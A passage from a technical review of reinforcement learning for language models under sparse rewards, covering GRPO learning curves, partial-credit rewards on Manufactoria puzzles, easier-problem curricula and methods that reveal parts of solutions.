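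It can also hold them back. Schaul and colleagues studied a system with two tasks that share one parameter, where the right answer to one task is the wrong answer to the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates on the two tasks, and write g₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1 − J₂). Then

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term is growth from the task's own successes, and the second is interference from the other task. If J₁ is 0.1% and J₂ has reached 50%, the interference is about 125 times as large as the growth, so the first task's success rate falls. That rate can recover only when the other task is nearly mastered and its updates become small, and by then the first task's rate may be much lower. With eight competing tasks, typical runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

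Training on one HAS puzzle presumably helps with the others far more than it hurts, since the same technique solves them all. In a mixed training set, though, a success rate that stays near zero could mean either slow growth or interference. A plot of 1/p would distinguish them, because 1/p rises under interference.

The optimiser can also change the growth law. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent root-mean-square size of its gradients. If rare successes supply nearly all of the gradient, this divisor shrinks in proportion to √p as successes become rarer. The average step is then proportional to √p, rather than to p as in plain gradient ascent. The success rate therefore grows at a rate proportional to p^(3/2), as in idealised GRPO, and 1/√p falls in a straight line. If other prompts supply most of the gradient, the divisor hardly changes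 and 1/p still falls in a straight line.

This affects the estimate of the starting rate. Under the p^(3/2) law, a 450-step plateau that begins at 0.01% is followed by a rise from 1% to 50% in about 50 steps, compared with six in the table above. Anyone who runs the test should plot both 1/p and 1/√p, because a bend in the first is not evidence of a discovery if the second is straight.

Clipping is a smaller worry for HAS, because it acts only once the model being updated has drifted from the model that generated the rollouts. Sun and colleagues let a token's probability rise by up to 30% before clipping starts and made only one update per batch, so the two models should be almost identical when the trainer computes the gradient. They also kept the learning rate constant, which matches the assumption in the growth equations. In runs with several updates per batch, clipping would mostly slow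 the jump, when probabilities change fastest.

### Published models of GRPO's learning curve

Several papers model how the success rate changes under GRPO, but most address other questions. Rad and colleagues studied how much an unreliable checker harms training. In their model, training moves towards correct answers whenever the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Above that threshold, checker errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. They tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and learning reversed where they had predicted.

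In their equations, if the checker accepts some wrong answers, the rewards keep varying even when correct answers have almost vanished, so the standard deviation no longer shrinks with p. GRPO then loses the boost it gets from dividing by a small standard deviation, and growth is again proportional to p² even in the ideal case. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong programs and the true success rate is 0.01%, about 99% of the rewarded programs are wrong, and the correct ones grow roughly ten times more slowly than with a perfect checker. The result also assumes that all wrong answers can be treated as one group. In practice, a particular wrong program that the checker accepts earns the full reward every time and could grow as fast as a correct one.

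When a problem has several kinds of correct answer, Rad and colleagues' model ends up using only the kind that was most common at the start. If its success rate is exactly zero, it stays at zero, and they conclude that RLVR can't extend a model beyond what it could already produce. Davis and Recht similarly say that, in practice, training stalls if neither the base model nor the engineer can supply a correct answer. Both arguments concern a success rate of exactly zero, and 128 failures per problem can't establish that the rate is zero.

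Mroueh's analysis includes the penalty for drifting away from the base model, with strength β. It gives the odds of success after each round of training in terms of the success rate before it:

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{1/(\beta\sigma)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon$$

Here p₀ is the base model's success rate, which must be above zero, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, adjusted by a small stabilising constant ε. Mroueh uses this recursion to prove that the success rate settles at a level above p₀. But with p₀ at 0.01%, β at 0.1 and ε at 0.00001, the success rate rises to almost 100% in a single round. There is no plateau because each round solves its optimisation problem completely, with exact knowledge of p and no limit on how far the model can move. We can therefore use the recursion to study the final success rate, but we can't treat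 its rounds as training steps.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extend this recursion to unreliable rewards and find that errors lower the final success rate, whereas Rad and colleagues found that errors affected only the speed of learning. The results differ because of the drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. Errors weaken the reward signal, so it counteracts the penalty less. Sun and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so the version without it is the closer match to HAS.

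One published model does have a slow start, for a completely different reason. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, treat the average reward as a weight on a spring with friction, moving towards its final level. Momentum in the optimiser (the practice of carrying over part of the previous step) acts as inertia, and so does the delay between generating rollouts and updating the model. In the version that they fit to data, a reward that starts near zero follows

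$$\frac{R(t)}{R_\infty} = 1-(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where R∞ is the final reward and ω sets the speed. The curve starts flat, rises fastest at t = 1/ω and then levels off. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, with groups of 4 and 16 and two seeds each. The formula accounted for at least 91% of the variation in the training-reward curves.

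This slow start is much too short to explain the HAS plateau. On Ghosh and colleagues' curve, the reward stays below 1% of its final level for only about 9% of the time it takes to get halfway, whereas under GRPO starting from 0.01%, it stays there for nearly 99% of that time. Their formulas also imply that a typical momentum setting of 0.9 provides inertia for only about ten steps. They derive the equation for small departures from the final reward, so it isn't meant to cover a success rate near zero.

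Inertia may not be the right explanation for their own runs either. They expect the small learning rate in those runs to make friction dominate, which should make inertia die away almost immediately, but the curve they fit assumes friction weak enough to leave a visible slow start. They compare this curve with a simple exponential, which rises fastest at the beginning and so has no slow phase. Amplification from a modest starting rate would be a more demanding comparison because it also gives an S-shaped curve.

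The two accounts differ on how group size affects the curve. Ghosh and colleagues predict that it changes the noise but not the average path, and their runs with groups of 4 and 16 roughly match this. The amplification equations give the same result when successes are common, because the weight is then close to 1/√(p(1 − p)) for any group size. When p is near zero, however, the weight is √(M − 1), which is 1.7 for groups of 4 and 3.9 for groups of 16. With plain gradient steps, groups of 16 should therefore get through the plateau in a little under half as many steps as groups of 4.

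## Partial credit as a way out of zero reward

Reinforcement learning can only amplify correct answers that the model already samples. When the model samples none, training can still make progress if the reward gives better failures a higher score than worse ones. Partial credit is easy to compute for programming tasks, because the checker already runs every test and can return the fraction that a program passes.

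### Ranking four failures

Suppose a puzzle has ten tests, and a group of four programs passes 0, 3, 5 and 5 of them. The mean partial-credit score is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.205.

| Tests passed | Full-pass reward | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.86 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.86 |

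The full-pass reward leaves the model unchanged. Partial credit makes the two best programs more likely and the worst one much less likely. The program that passes three tests also becomes slightly less likely, because GRPO compares each score with the group average and three is below it. As the average rises, programs that pass only five tests will also fall below it and become less likely. In principle, scores can keep rising until some program passes all ten tests.

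GRPO also magnifies small differences in reward. If three programs pass five tests and the fourth passes six, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct program in a group of four would get under the full-pass reward. This helps only if passing the sixth test is a step towards a solution.

### A factory that accepts every tape

With partial credit, reward can stop rising before the model solves the task. In the HAS puzzle with the pattern BRRR and ten test tapes, a correct factory accepts BRRR, BRRRB, BBRRR, RBRRR and RRBRRR, and rejects BRR, BBRR, BRBR, RBRR and RRRBR. A factory that sends every robot straight to the end node passes five of the ten tests. It needs no pullers, so a model can easily learn to write it every time.

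| Factory | Tests passed | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every tape | 5 | the whole search |
| Has one red/blue puller, with any routes | 5 | nearly the whole search |
| Accepts tapes with an odd number of reds | 8 | the whole search |
| Accepts only tapes that start with BRRR | 7 | a restart when a match breaks off |
| Searches correctly, but the last route leads back to the start | 5 | one changed word |
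| Searches correctly, but lacks a keyword and does not run | 0 | one added word |

Adding one puller to the accept-everything factory never raises its score, whatever the routes. The highest-scoring factory in the table counts reds and does no searching, while the two factories that are one word away from a solution score 5 and 0.

Once the model writes the accept-everything factory in all 16 rollouts, every reward is 0.5 and every advantage is 0, so the model gets no learning signal, just as when every reward was 0. Before that point, partial credit discourages the attempts that could lead to higher rewards. If 15 rollouts accept everything and one tries a search that passes only three tests, the search gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. In its place, a factory that passes six or more tests would get +3.87, but the model has to sample it first.

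Something like this may have happened when Sun and colleagues trained on partial credit alone and the score levelled off after about 100 steps. They do not show any programs from that stage, so factories that accept everything are only one possible explanation for the plateau.

### Switching to the full-pass reward

Partial credit hinders training once correct programs appear. Suppose that in a group of 16, one program passes all ten tests, seven pass nine, and eight pass five. Under partial credit, the correct program gets an advantage of +1.42 and each of the seven near misses gets +0.93, so the near misses together get more than four times the correct program's weight. Under the full-pass reward, the correct program gets +3.87 and every other program gets −0.26. Switching to the full-pass reward also gives the accept-everything factory the same reward as every other failure, so training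 no longer favors it over attempts at a search.

The warm-up therefore only needs to raise the rate of correct programs enough for the full-pass reward to reinforce them. The wait on the plateau is roughly inversely proportional to the starting success rate, so a warm-up that raised the rate from 0.001% to 0.01% would shorten the wait about tenfold, although both rates look like zero on a chart. A short warm-up could have led to the jump on HAS in this way, even though the jump still took about 450 steps after the switch.

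By the same arithmetic, a warm-up should help even when the base model sometimes succeeds. Progress on REGEX was faster and steadier after a 100-step warm-up, which fits this prediction, but Sun and colleagues compared single runs, so part of the difference could be luck.

### Reusing successes and showing the failures

The next bottleneck is that the first correct programs are rare and GRPO normally uses each one once. Experience replay stores them and reuses them in later groups. If a group contains 16 new failures and three stored successes, and the trainer calculates advantages over all 19, each stored success gets +2.31 and each failure gets −0.43. Without the stored successes, the group would contribute nothing. This explains why the jump on HAS came earlier with replay.

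Convergence was then slower, and Sun and colleagues think the likely cause is that the stored answers are off-policy, meaning that an earlier version of the model wrote them. The stored answers also reduce the influence of newer ones. When eight of 16 new programs are correct, adding three stored successes lowers the advantage of each new success from +1.00 to +0.85, and part of the update goes to text that the model might no longer produce.

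Inserting the failed tests into an unfinished rollout also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. Sun and colleagues again suspect off-policy text, since the checker, not the model, wrote the feedback. Another possible problem is that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model repairs its program after reading the feedback, the update also reinforces the earlier, broken program unless the trainer excludes it. The feedback also makes the task easier than the final test, where the model isn't told which tapes it got wrong.

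### When the score stops pointing at a solution

The method fails most clearly on PREPEND, the harder Manufactoria family. A typical puzzle requires adding BR (blue, then red) to the front of the tape, but painters can only add segments at the back. If the tape starts with only red and blue segments, one solution is to paint yellow, blue and red at the back, move segments one at a time from the front to the back until yellow reaches the front, and then remove the yellow.

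Partial credit gives a model almost no reward for progress toward this solution. A factory that just paints BR at the back gives the right result only if the tape is empty or consists of repeated BRs. Adding only the yellow marker or only the loop passes no further tests. A model could therefore learn to pass a few easy tests and then stop improving, which matches the modest rise and early levelling-off that Sun and colleagues report. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of the family and the capacity of the model, and they don't show the programs, so the explanation above is a guess.

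Ordinary programming problems pose a milder form of the same difficulty. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 problems from programming contests and interview practice. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. In their main comparison, which used GRPO, partial credit helped early on, but by the end models trained with the two rewards performed almost equally well on new problems.

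| Reward | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-pass throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Partial credit throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Partial credit for 256 steps, then full-pass | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The first two runs had different outcomes on only 97 of the 3,521 training problems, and 774 remained unsolved in both. Partial credit therefore did not help the model solve many problems that it could not solve with the full-pass reward.

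To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which a whole group had failed and obtained a correct program y* for each from a stronger model. They then applied one small GRPO update, using partial credit, and measured whether y* became more likely. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^*) \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_i)\cdot \nabla \log \pi(y^*)\big)$$

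where π is the probability the model gives to a program, and the y_i are the failed programs with advantages A_i. The product in brackets measures how far making y_i more likely also makes y* more likely. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the total is positive only if programs with higher scores also tend to have larger products. This gives a precise meaning to the requirement that a graded reward should rank failures by their nearness to a solution.

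The measured change in the probability of y* was close to zero. The probability rose noticeably more when Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group. Individual failures often had opposite effects on it. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and scored higher than a flawed program that used a better approach.

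They also had a language model label each failure as either a fixable version of y* or a different and unhelpful approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, the best unhelpful program outscored the best fixable one. The labels depend on a single reference solution, so the model may label a fixable program unhelpful because it uses another algorithm. The gradient test has a similar limitation, since an update could favour a correct program other than y*.

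These results are compatible with the HAS jump. By the end of training, the models in this study could solve most of their training problems under either reward, so the full-pass reward had many successes to reinforce. In HAS, essentially one technique solves every puzzle, and partial progress on any of them can help with the rest. But the study is good evidence against treating partial credit as a general remedy for hard programming problems.

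### Changing what earns credit

Counting tests equally is part of the trouble, because most tests in a typical suite are easy. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a large collection of programming problems using an 8-billion-parameter model. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training began. A program can therefore beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without any progress on the hard ones.

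Wang and colleagues' method gives a test less weight if many programs pass it, and less still if many other tests have a similar pass rate. It combines the weighted score with a reward for passing every test. With up to four attempts per problem, the model solved 40.4% of a set of contest problems, compared with 31.6% under ordinary GRPO and 29.4% when the fraction of tests passed was the only reward. The method also changes other parts of GRPO. Without the partial-credit term, it solved 34.7%, so about six points of the nine-point gain over ordinary GRPO came from partial credit.

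Reweighting the tests would not solve the toy puzzle above, because it would only move the model from one useless program to another. If 15 factories accept everything and one rejects everything, the tests that the odd one passes are rarely passed and get more weight, so it receives the highest reward. Once most factories reject everything, accepting everything earns the higher reward instead.

A reward can also give credit before a program passes any test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests it passes. This separates programs that would otherwise all score zero. But a program that prints nonsense for every test still gets 0.6, so the model can also stall at that score.

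In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied graded rewards on a simpler task, where the model had to produce one particular film quotation. They based the reward on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. To get a score between 0 and 1, they divided this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1.

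A model with 1.7 billion parameters initially produced the quotation in 0.48% of samples. Training on exact matches raised this to 10.0%, and training on edit distance raised it to 48.8%. The target spelled "youre" without an apostrophe, and an otherwise correct text with the apostrophe scores about 0.99 under the edit-distance reward. Fixing this last error therefore adds little reward, which is also why training on programs needs to switch to a full-pass reward.

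The second task, a competition problem, was to count the integer pairs x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two lines with 67 and 51 integer points in that range. Both lines contain the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A 32-billion-parameter model acted as a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, and checked each answer for five milestones.

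The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later ones were worth more so that the model would not learn to complete only the early steps. The correct answer, 117, earned 1, and 118, which counts the origin twice, earned 0.6. Answers that kept repeating the same steps lost 0.3. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave 5 correct answers in 128 samples. After training, it gave 13 correct answers with a success-only reward and 118 with the milestones.

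Clay and colleagues conclude that a model can learn behaviour it almost never produced before if the reward is detailed and accurate enough. But their successful cases all started from a success rate that ordinary sampling could detect. An 8-billion-parameter model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples was still at 0% after training on edit distance. Models they had trained to avoid the target also stayed at 0%. One of these, on the mathematics problem, reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever giving the correct answer. That is the score for completing all five milestones or answering 118, so the model seems to have learned everything it could from the graded part of the reward. Step-level rewards also failed on the path-finding task that Prakash and Buvanesh used.

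The success-only runs may also have ended too soon. If a success rate grows at a speed proportional to its own square, going from 0.48% to 10% takes roughly 95% of the time needed to reach 50%. In a longer run, the success rate might have jumped without any graded reward.

### Learning from groups with no correct answer

Some methods learn from failed groups without ranking the failures. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) makes every failed answer less likely, but penalises tokens less where the model was uncertain, to leave room for other lines of reasoning. The method beat GRPO by up to 8.6 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, but it also rewards groups in which every answer is correct, so the gain can't be attributed to the failures alone. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added the method to a different GRPO setup and found results close to the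 baseline. Penalising all failures equally gives the model no direction towards a correct answer, and if a correct program closely resembles the failed ones, its probability may fall with theirs.

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the known final answer to repair a failed attempt. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adjusts the embeddings of the first 80% of the failed reasoning in ten small steps, without changing the model. The adjustments make the correct answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely, while keeping the text fluent. A constraint keeps the embeddings within the range spanned by real tokens, since otherwise the adjustments could encode the answer in numbers that correspond to no text.

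The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted reasoning. If it reaches the correct answer, the method converts the embeddings back into tokens and adds the result to the training group, which now contains a success.

Guo and colleagues tested this on about 14,000 competition mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts on 6,580 of them, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so on 3,642. The method found a correct answer to about 40% of the problems the smaller model had failed. The table gives the smaller model's average results on four benchmarks after training only on those problems.

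| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | – |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 |

Without the pull towards the known answer, pass@32 fell to 39.6%, below the untrained model's score. For the larger model, the full method raised pass@1 from 18.2% to 22.6%, but pass@32 only from 64.4% to 65.1%.

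Thirty-two failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 9% success rate would fail all 32 attempts about one time in twenty. The gain from larger groups suggests that the model could have solved many of these problems with more samples. A correct final number also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, especially when the method has steered the text towards that number. The method would be hard to apply to Manufactoria, where the known answer would have to be the program itself.

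### How much of the procedure the reward supplies

Each of these signals requires its designer to know something about the solution, which affects what a later success can prove.

| Signal | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | the correct result for each test |
| Edit distance | the complete target text |
| Five milestones | an outline of the derivation and a common mistake |
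| LatentRevise | the final answer |

Edit distance reveals the whole answer, and reproducing the quotation involves no procedure to discover. The milestone reward leaves the model to work out the algebra, but it identifies the steps to take, even the final subtraction. Clay and colleagues report that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had used in earlier fine-tuning, so it was not copying a text, though the reward had indicated which steps were useful.

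The HAS warm-up supplies much less. Partial credit uses the same tests as the full-pass reward and only gives their results in more detail. With ten tests, it has eleven possible levels instead of two, but none of them contains information about states or restarts.

The choice of tests can still guide the model. In the toy puzzle, a factory earns credit on BRRR and BRRRB if it follows the pattern from the first segment, and on BBRRR if it also handles a repeated blue. Someone who knows where simple programs fail could write tests that lead to the solution in small steps, which would put part of the procedure into the reward. Sun and colleagues generated their puzzles from templates and used the same kind of reward on PREPEND, where it did not lead to a solution. The HAS reward could score one factory above another for handling more tapes, but the model still had to produce the search itself.

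## Easier problems in the training mixture

A trainer can add easier problems that the model sometimes solves, instead of giving partial credit on hard ones. The model is still rewarded only for success, in the hope that what it learns on the easier problems carries over to the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on the path-finding task where their model never sampled a correct answer.

### Finding one path among ten

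The task uses a star graph, in which several branches run from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists the connections between arbitrarily numbered nodes and names the centre and the far end of one branch. The model must write out the path from the centre to that end. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches and each path has ten nodes, counting the centre, so the graph has 91 nodes.

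The difficulty lies in the first step, as *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) points out. After that, each node has only one successor, which the model can look up in the list. The centre has ten, and nothing near it shows which one leads to the destination. A model can search by following a branch to its end, returning to the centre if the branch was wrong, and trying another. (Working backwards from the destination would avoid the choice, but the traces that Prakash and Buvanesh describe show forward search.)

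The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it correctly would be right one time in ten, so a model that never succeeds can't reliably do even that.

### Why rewards for single steps were also zero

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, three of them meant to help when rewards are sparse, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. On small graphs with three branches and three-node paths, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time at the start, the model learned the task with all four methods. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

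The plainest method, Dr. GRPO, is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so the zero-reward barrier stops it too. VinePPO instead divides each answer into steps and gives each step its own advantage. It has the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates:

$$A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

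If one of three continuations started before a step succeeds, and two of three started after it succeed, the step gets an advantage of +1/3. If no continuation ever succeeds, both success rates are 0, so even a correct step gets an advantage of 0. Prakash and Buvanesh increased the number of continuations and trained about five times longer than with Dr. GRPO, but neither helped.

Progress rewards use the same subtraction, but a separate model, called a prover, writes the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers, which solved the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time. About half of the step-level advantages were now non-zero with the weaker prover and 60% with the stronger one, but the trained model's success rate stayed at zero. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

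They think the provers were too unlike the model in training. A prover may recover from a position where the weaker model would fail, so its success is a poor guide to which steps that model should take. The provers may also have been too strong, because if a prover nearly always succeeds, its success can't be used to tell good steps from bad ones. The method takes the best of four attempts, which would raise a 65% success rate to more than 98% if the attempts were independent.

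The subtraction may also have encouraged the endless text. The step-level advantages over a whole answer add up to the prover's success rate at the end minus its success rate at the start. An answer that finishes with the wrong path therefore gets a negative total, and a model can postpone that loss by continuing to write. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

The fourth method, best-of-N-aware training, rewards the model for getting at least one of N answers right, which should encourage variety. But when nearly every answer fails, it puts very large weights on making failed answers less likely. Even on graphs with five branches and five-node paths, which Dr. GRPO can solve, the model's text collapsed into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

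In a blog post about the experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct answers helped. They left this method out of the comparison because they wanted to study what a trainer can do without such answers.

### Which easier graphs help

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

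| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model must do to solve them | Result on 10-by-10 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5-node paths | follow a branch, return, try several others | solved, about 85% |
| 2 branches, 5-node paths | follow a branch, try at most one other | unsolved |
| 5 branches, 2-node paths | look up one connection | unsolved |
| All three kinds | all of the above | solved |

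The training reward stayed near 0.5 with the two unsuccessful mixtures because the model learned almost nothing beyond the easy half. When the easy graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two branches before answering, even on graphs with ten. When the easy graphs had two-node paths, the destination was next to the centre, so the model never needed to search them, and its traces on harder graphs showed no backtracking.

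The model probably also made mistakes on the longer branches, because stopping after two branches can't fully explain its failures. A model that checked two of ten branches without error would find the destination one time in five, which would raise the average training reward to about 0.6.

The 5-by-5 graphs require the same search as the larger, harder graphs, but with fewer steps. Suppose a model tries branches in random order, reads each to its end, and answers incorrectly if it gets any lookup wrong. A branch takes four lookups in the small graph and nine in the large one.

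| Accuracy of each lookup | Success on 5-by-5 | Success on 10-by-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 34% | 6% |
| 99% | 89% | 63% |

At 50% accuracy, the small graphs give a model about 70 times as many successes to learn from as the large graphs do. Learning from these successes makes its lookups more reliable, which also raises its success rate on the large graphs, even without any reward from them. This is a simplification, since a real model must also learn to return to the centre and keep searching.

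The 65% prover is direct evidence of such transfer. Prakash and Buvanesh had trained it only on 5-by-5 graphs, yet it solved most 10-by-10 graphs. At that success rate, about 88% of groups of five answers contain both a success and a failure, so the model can then learn from the hard graphs themselves. In the mixture, therefore, the easy graphs were probably the main reason the model got past the zero-reward barrier.

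Prakash and Buvanesh say that what transfers is skills, meaning sequences of actions that belong together. A model that already knows how to follow a branch and come back only has to search among such sequences, and there are far fewer of them than possible sequences of tokens. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer on a related task. They prove that training that rewards only success finds the step-by-step procedure when the data contain enough short examples, but becomes infeasible as those examples vanish.

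Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which easy problems will teach the right skills. The useful 5-by-5 graphs made up only a quarter of the full mixture, which worked even though it included two unhelpful kinds of problem. But they tested only one small model on one artificial task, and all the added problems were versions of that task.

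### Two curricula of similar difficulty

Sun and colleagues tested the choice of easier problems on Manufactoria. Instead of using the partial-credit warm-up, they trained the model in three stages: basic puzzle families, then one of two intermediate families (REGEX or COMPR), and finally HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally hard, judging by the average scores of four language models. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate levelled off at a low value after training on COMPR.

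Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the puzzles. REGEX and HAS require a program that recognises patterns of colours. COMPR requires a program that reads the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and accepts the tape if the number is, for example, at least 27.

HAS requires restarts, which the base model's failed BRRR program lacked. REGEX often doesn't require them, because a pattern must fit the whole tape and a program can reject the tape at a mismatch. Training on REGEX could still have taught the model to use nodes to record how much of a pattern it had matched, so that it only had to learn restarts in the final stage.

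The comparison covers only one pair of families and apparently one run of each curriculum, so other explanations remain possible. The difficulty ratings came from other models, so COMPR may have been harder for this one. Training on COMPR may also have made the model worse at learning anything new. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in an 8-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's accuracy on a fact-checking task fell to about zero within 40 steps of further training and stayed there, although a model without the mathematics training could learn the task. Training on HAS after only the basic families would help show whether COMPR did harm or just didn't help.

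### When easy problems get in the way

On competition mathematics, adding easier problems reduced the gains on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 problems that the model from the HAS experiment had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. Training on these alone raised its success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. When the mixture also included 256 easier problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time, its success rate on the hard problems reached only 8.2%. With a thousand easier problems, it reached 2.2%.

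The success rate on these problems started at 0.6%, so the comparison is about how easy problems affect the amplification of rare successes. The star-graph model, by contrast, had no successes to amplify.

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to ray interference, the effect that Schaul and colleagues described. To isolate it, they trained on one hard problem and one easy one. On its own, the hard problem often gave no reward until a lucky success, after which the model learned it quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject delayed this considerably. A related easy problem with a similar starting success rate did much less harm, and may have helped slightly. (The paper describes it as faster than training on the hard problem alone in one place and slower in another.)

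Like the REGEX and COMPR comparison, the two-problem experiment thus found that equally difficult problems can have very different effects. This also limits when the advice to mix in everything available applies. One search procedure solves all the star graphs, but a collection of mathematics problems requires many techniques, so practice on one problem may do little to help with the next.

Researchers can generate related problems from the hard ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model failed to solve in 64 attempts and rewrites them in easier formats, such as multiple choice, with the same underlying answer. After rejection fine-tuning on the easier versions, the model also did better on the originals. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) generates easier descendants of 1,250 problems that a much larger model had failed eight times each, and also reports gains on the originals.

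Adding easier problems does not always help much. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on chains of easy, medium and hard programming problems gave only modest improvements, which depended on the order and proportions of the problems.

### Starting from part of a solution

A hard problem also becomes easier if the prompt includes the beginning of its solution, and the easier version is certain to be related to the original. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues explain the advantage with a calculation in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, it completes the whole solution with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.5 and 16 steps, one attempt in 65,536 succeeds on average. If the prompt reveals all but the last step, half of all attempts succeed. Once the model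 has learned the last step, the trainer can hide the one before it, and continue this way back to the first step.

The AdaBack method adjusts how much of the solution it reveals separately for each problem. If the average reward for a group of answers falls below a threshold, the model sees more of the solution next time; otherwise, it sees less. The method was tested on an artificial task with 16 positions. At each position, the model writes one bit of its choice, followed by a bit that must equal the parity of the chosen bit, the input bit and the previous parity bit. Random guessing therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

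A one-billion-parameter model first learned the format by imitating 1,024 solved examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then left its reward at 0.1, the credit for a correctly formatted answer. With AdaBack, it solved the task in under 700 steps. An older method, which mixes fixed portions of the solutions instead of adapting them, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 steps. So the order and timing of the easier problems can matter as well as their content.

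Revealing part of a solution also helped on math problems where the success rate was not strictly zero. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the base model succeed at least once. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, but did not train the model to reproduce the openings. When tested without openings, the trained model solved 15.5% of the hard problems on the first attempt and 42.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 13.6% and 32.9% after ordinary training. Training with openings also protected the model from interference by easy problems. With a thousand easy problems in the mixture, it still reached 14.0%, while the model trained without openings reached 2.2%.

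Practice from the middle of a solution can help a model that has to start at the beginning. Qu and colleagues think this is because the model often goes back over the given steps in its own words, and so learns to succeed from positions it can reach unaided. To test this, they instructed the model not to repeat or refer to the given steps. It then did better on problems that included those steps and worse on problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

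Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, used the model's own solutions instead of human ones. They chose a thousand mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, then kept sampling from the model until it had solved every one. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on the resulting openings together with the original problems. Final accuracy on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative, which trained the model to imitate the sampled solutions before reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same total compute, including the initial sampling.

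The starting model could therefore solve every problem in the set, but too rarely for ordinary training to use those successes. The model had also written all of the openings itself, so no part of the procedure came from outside.

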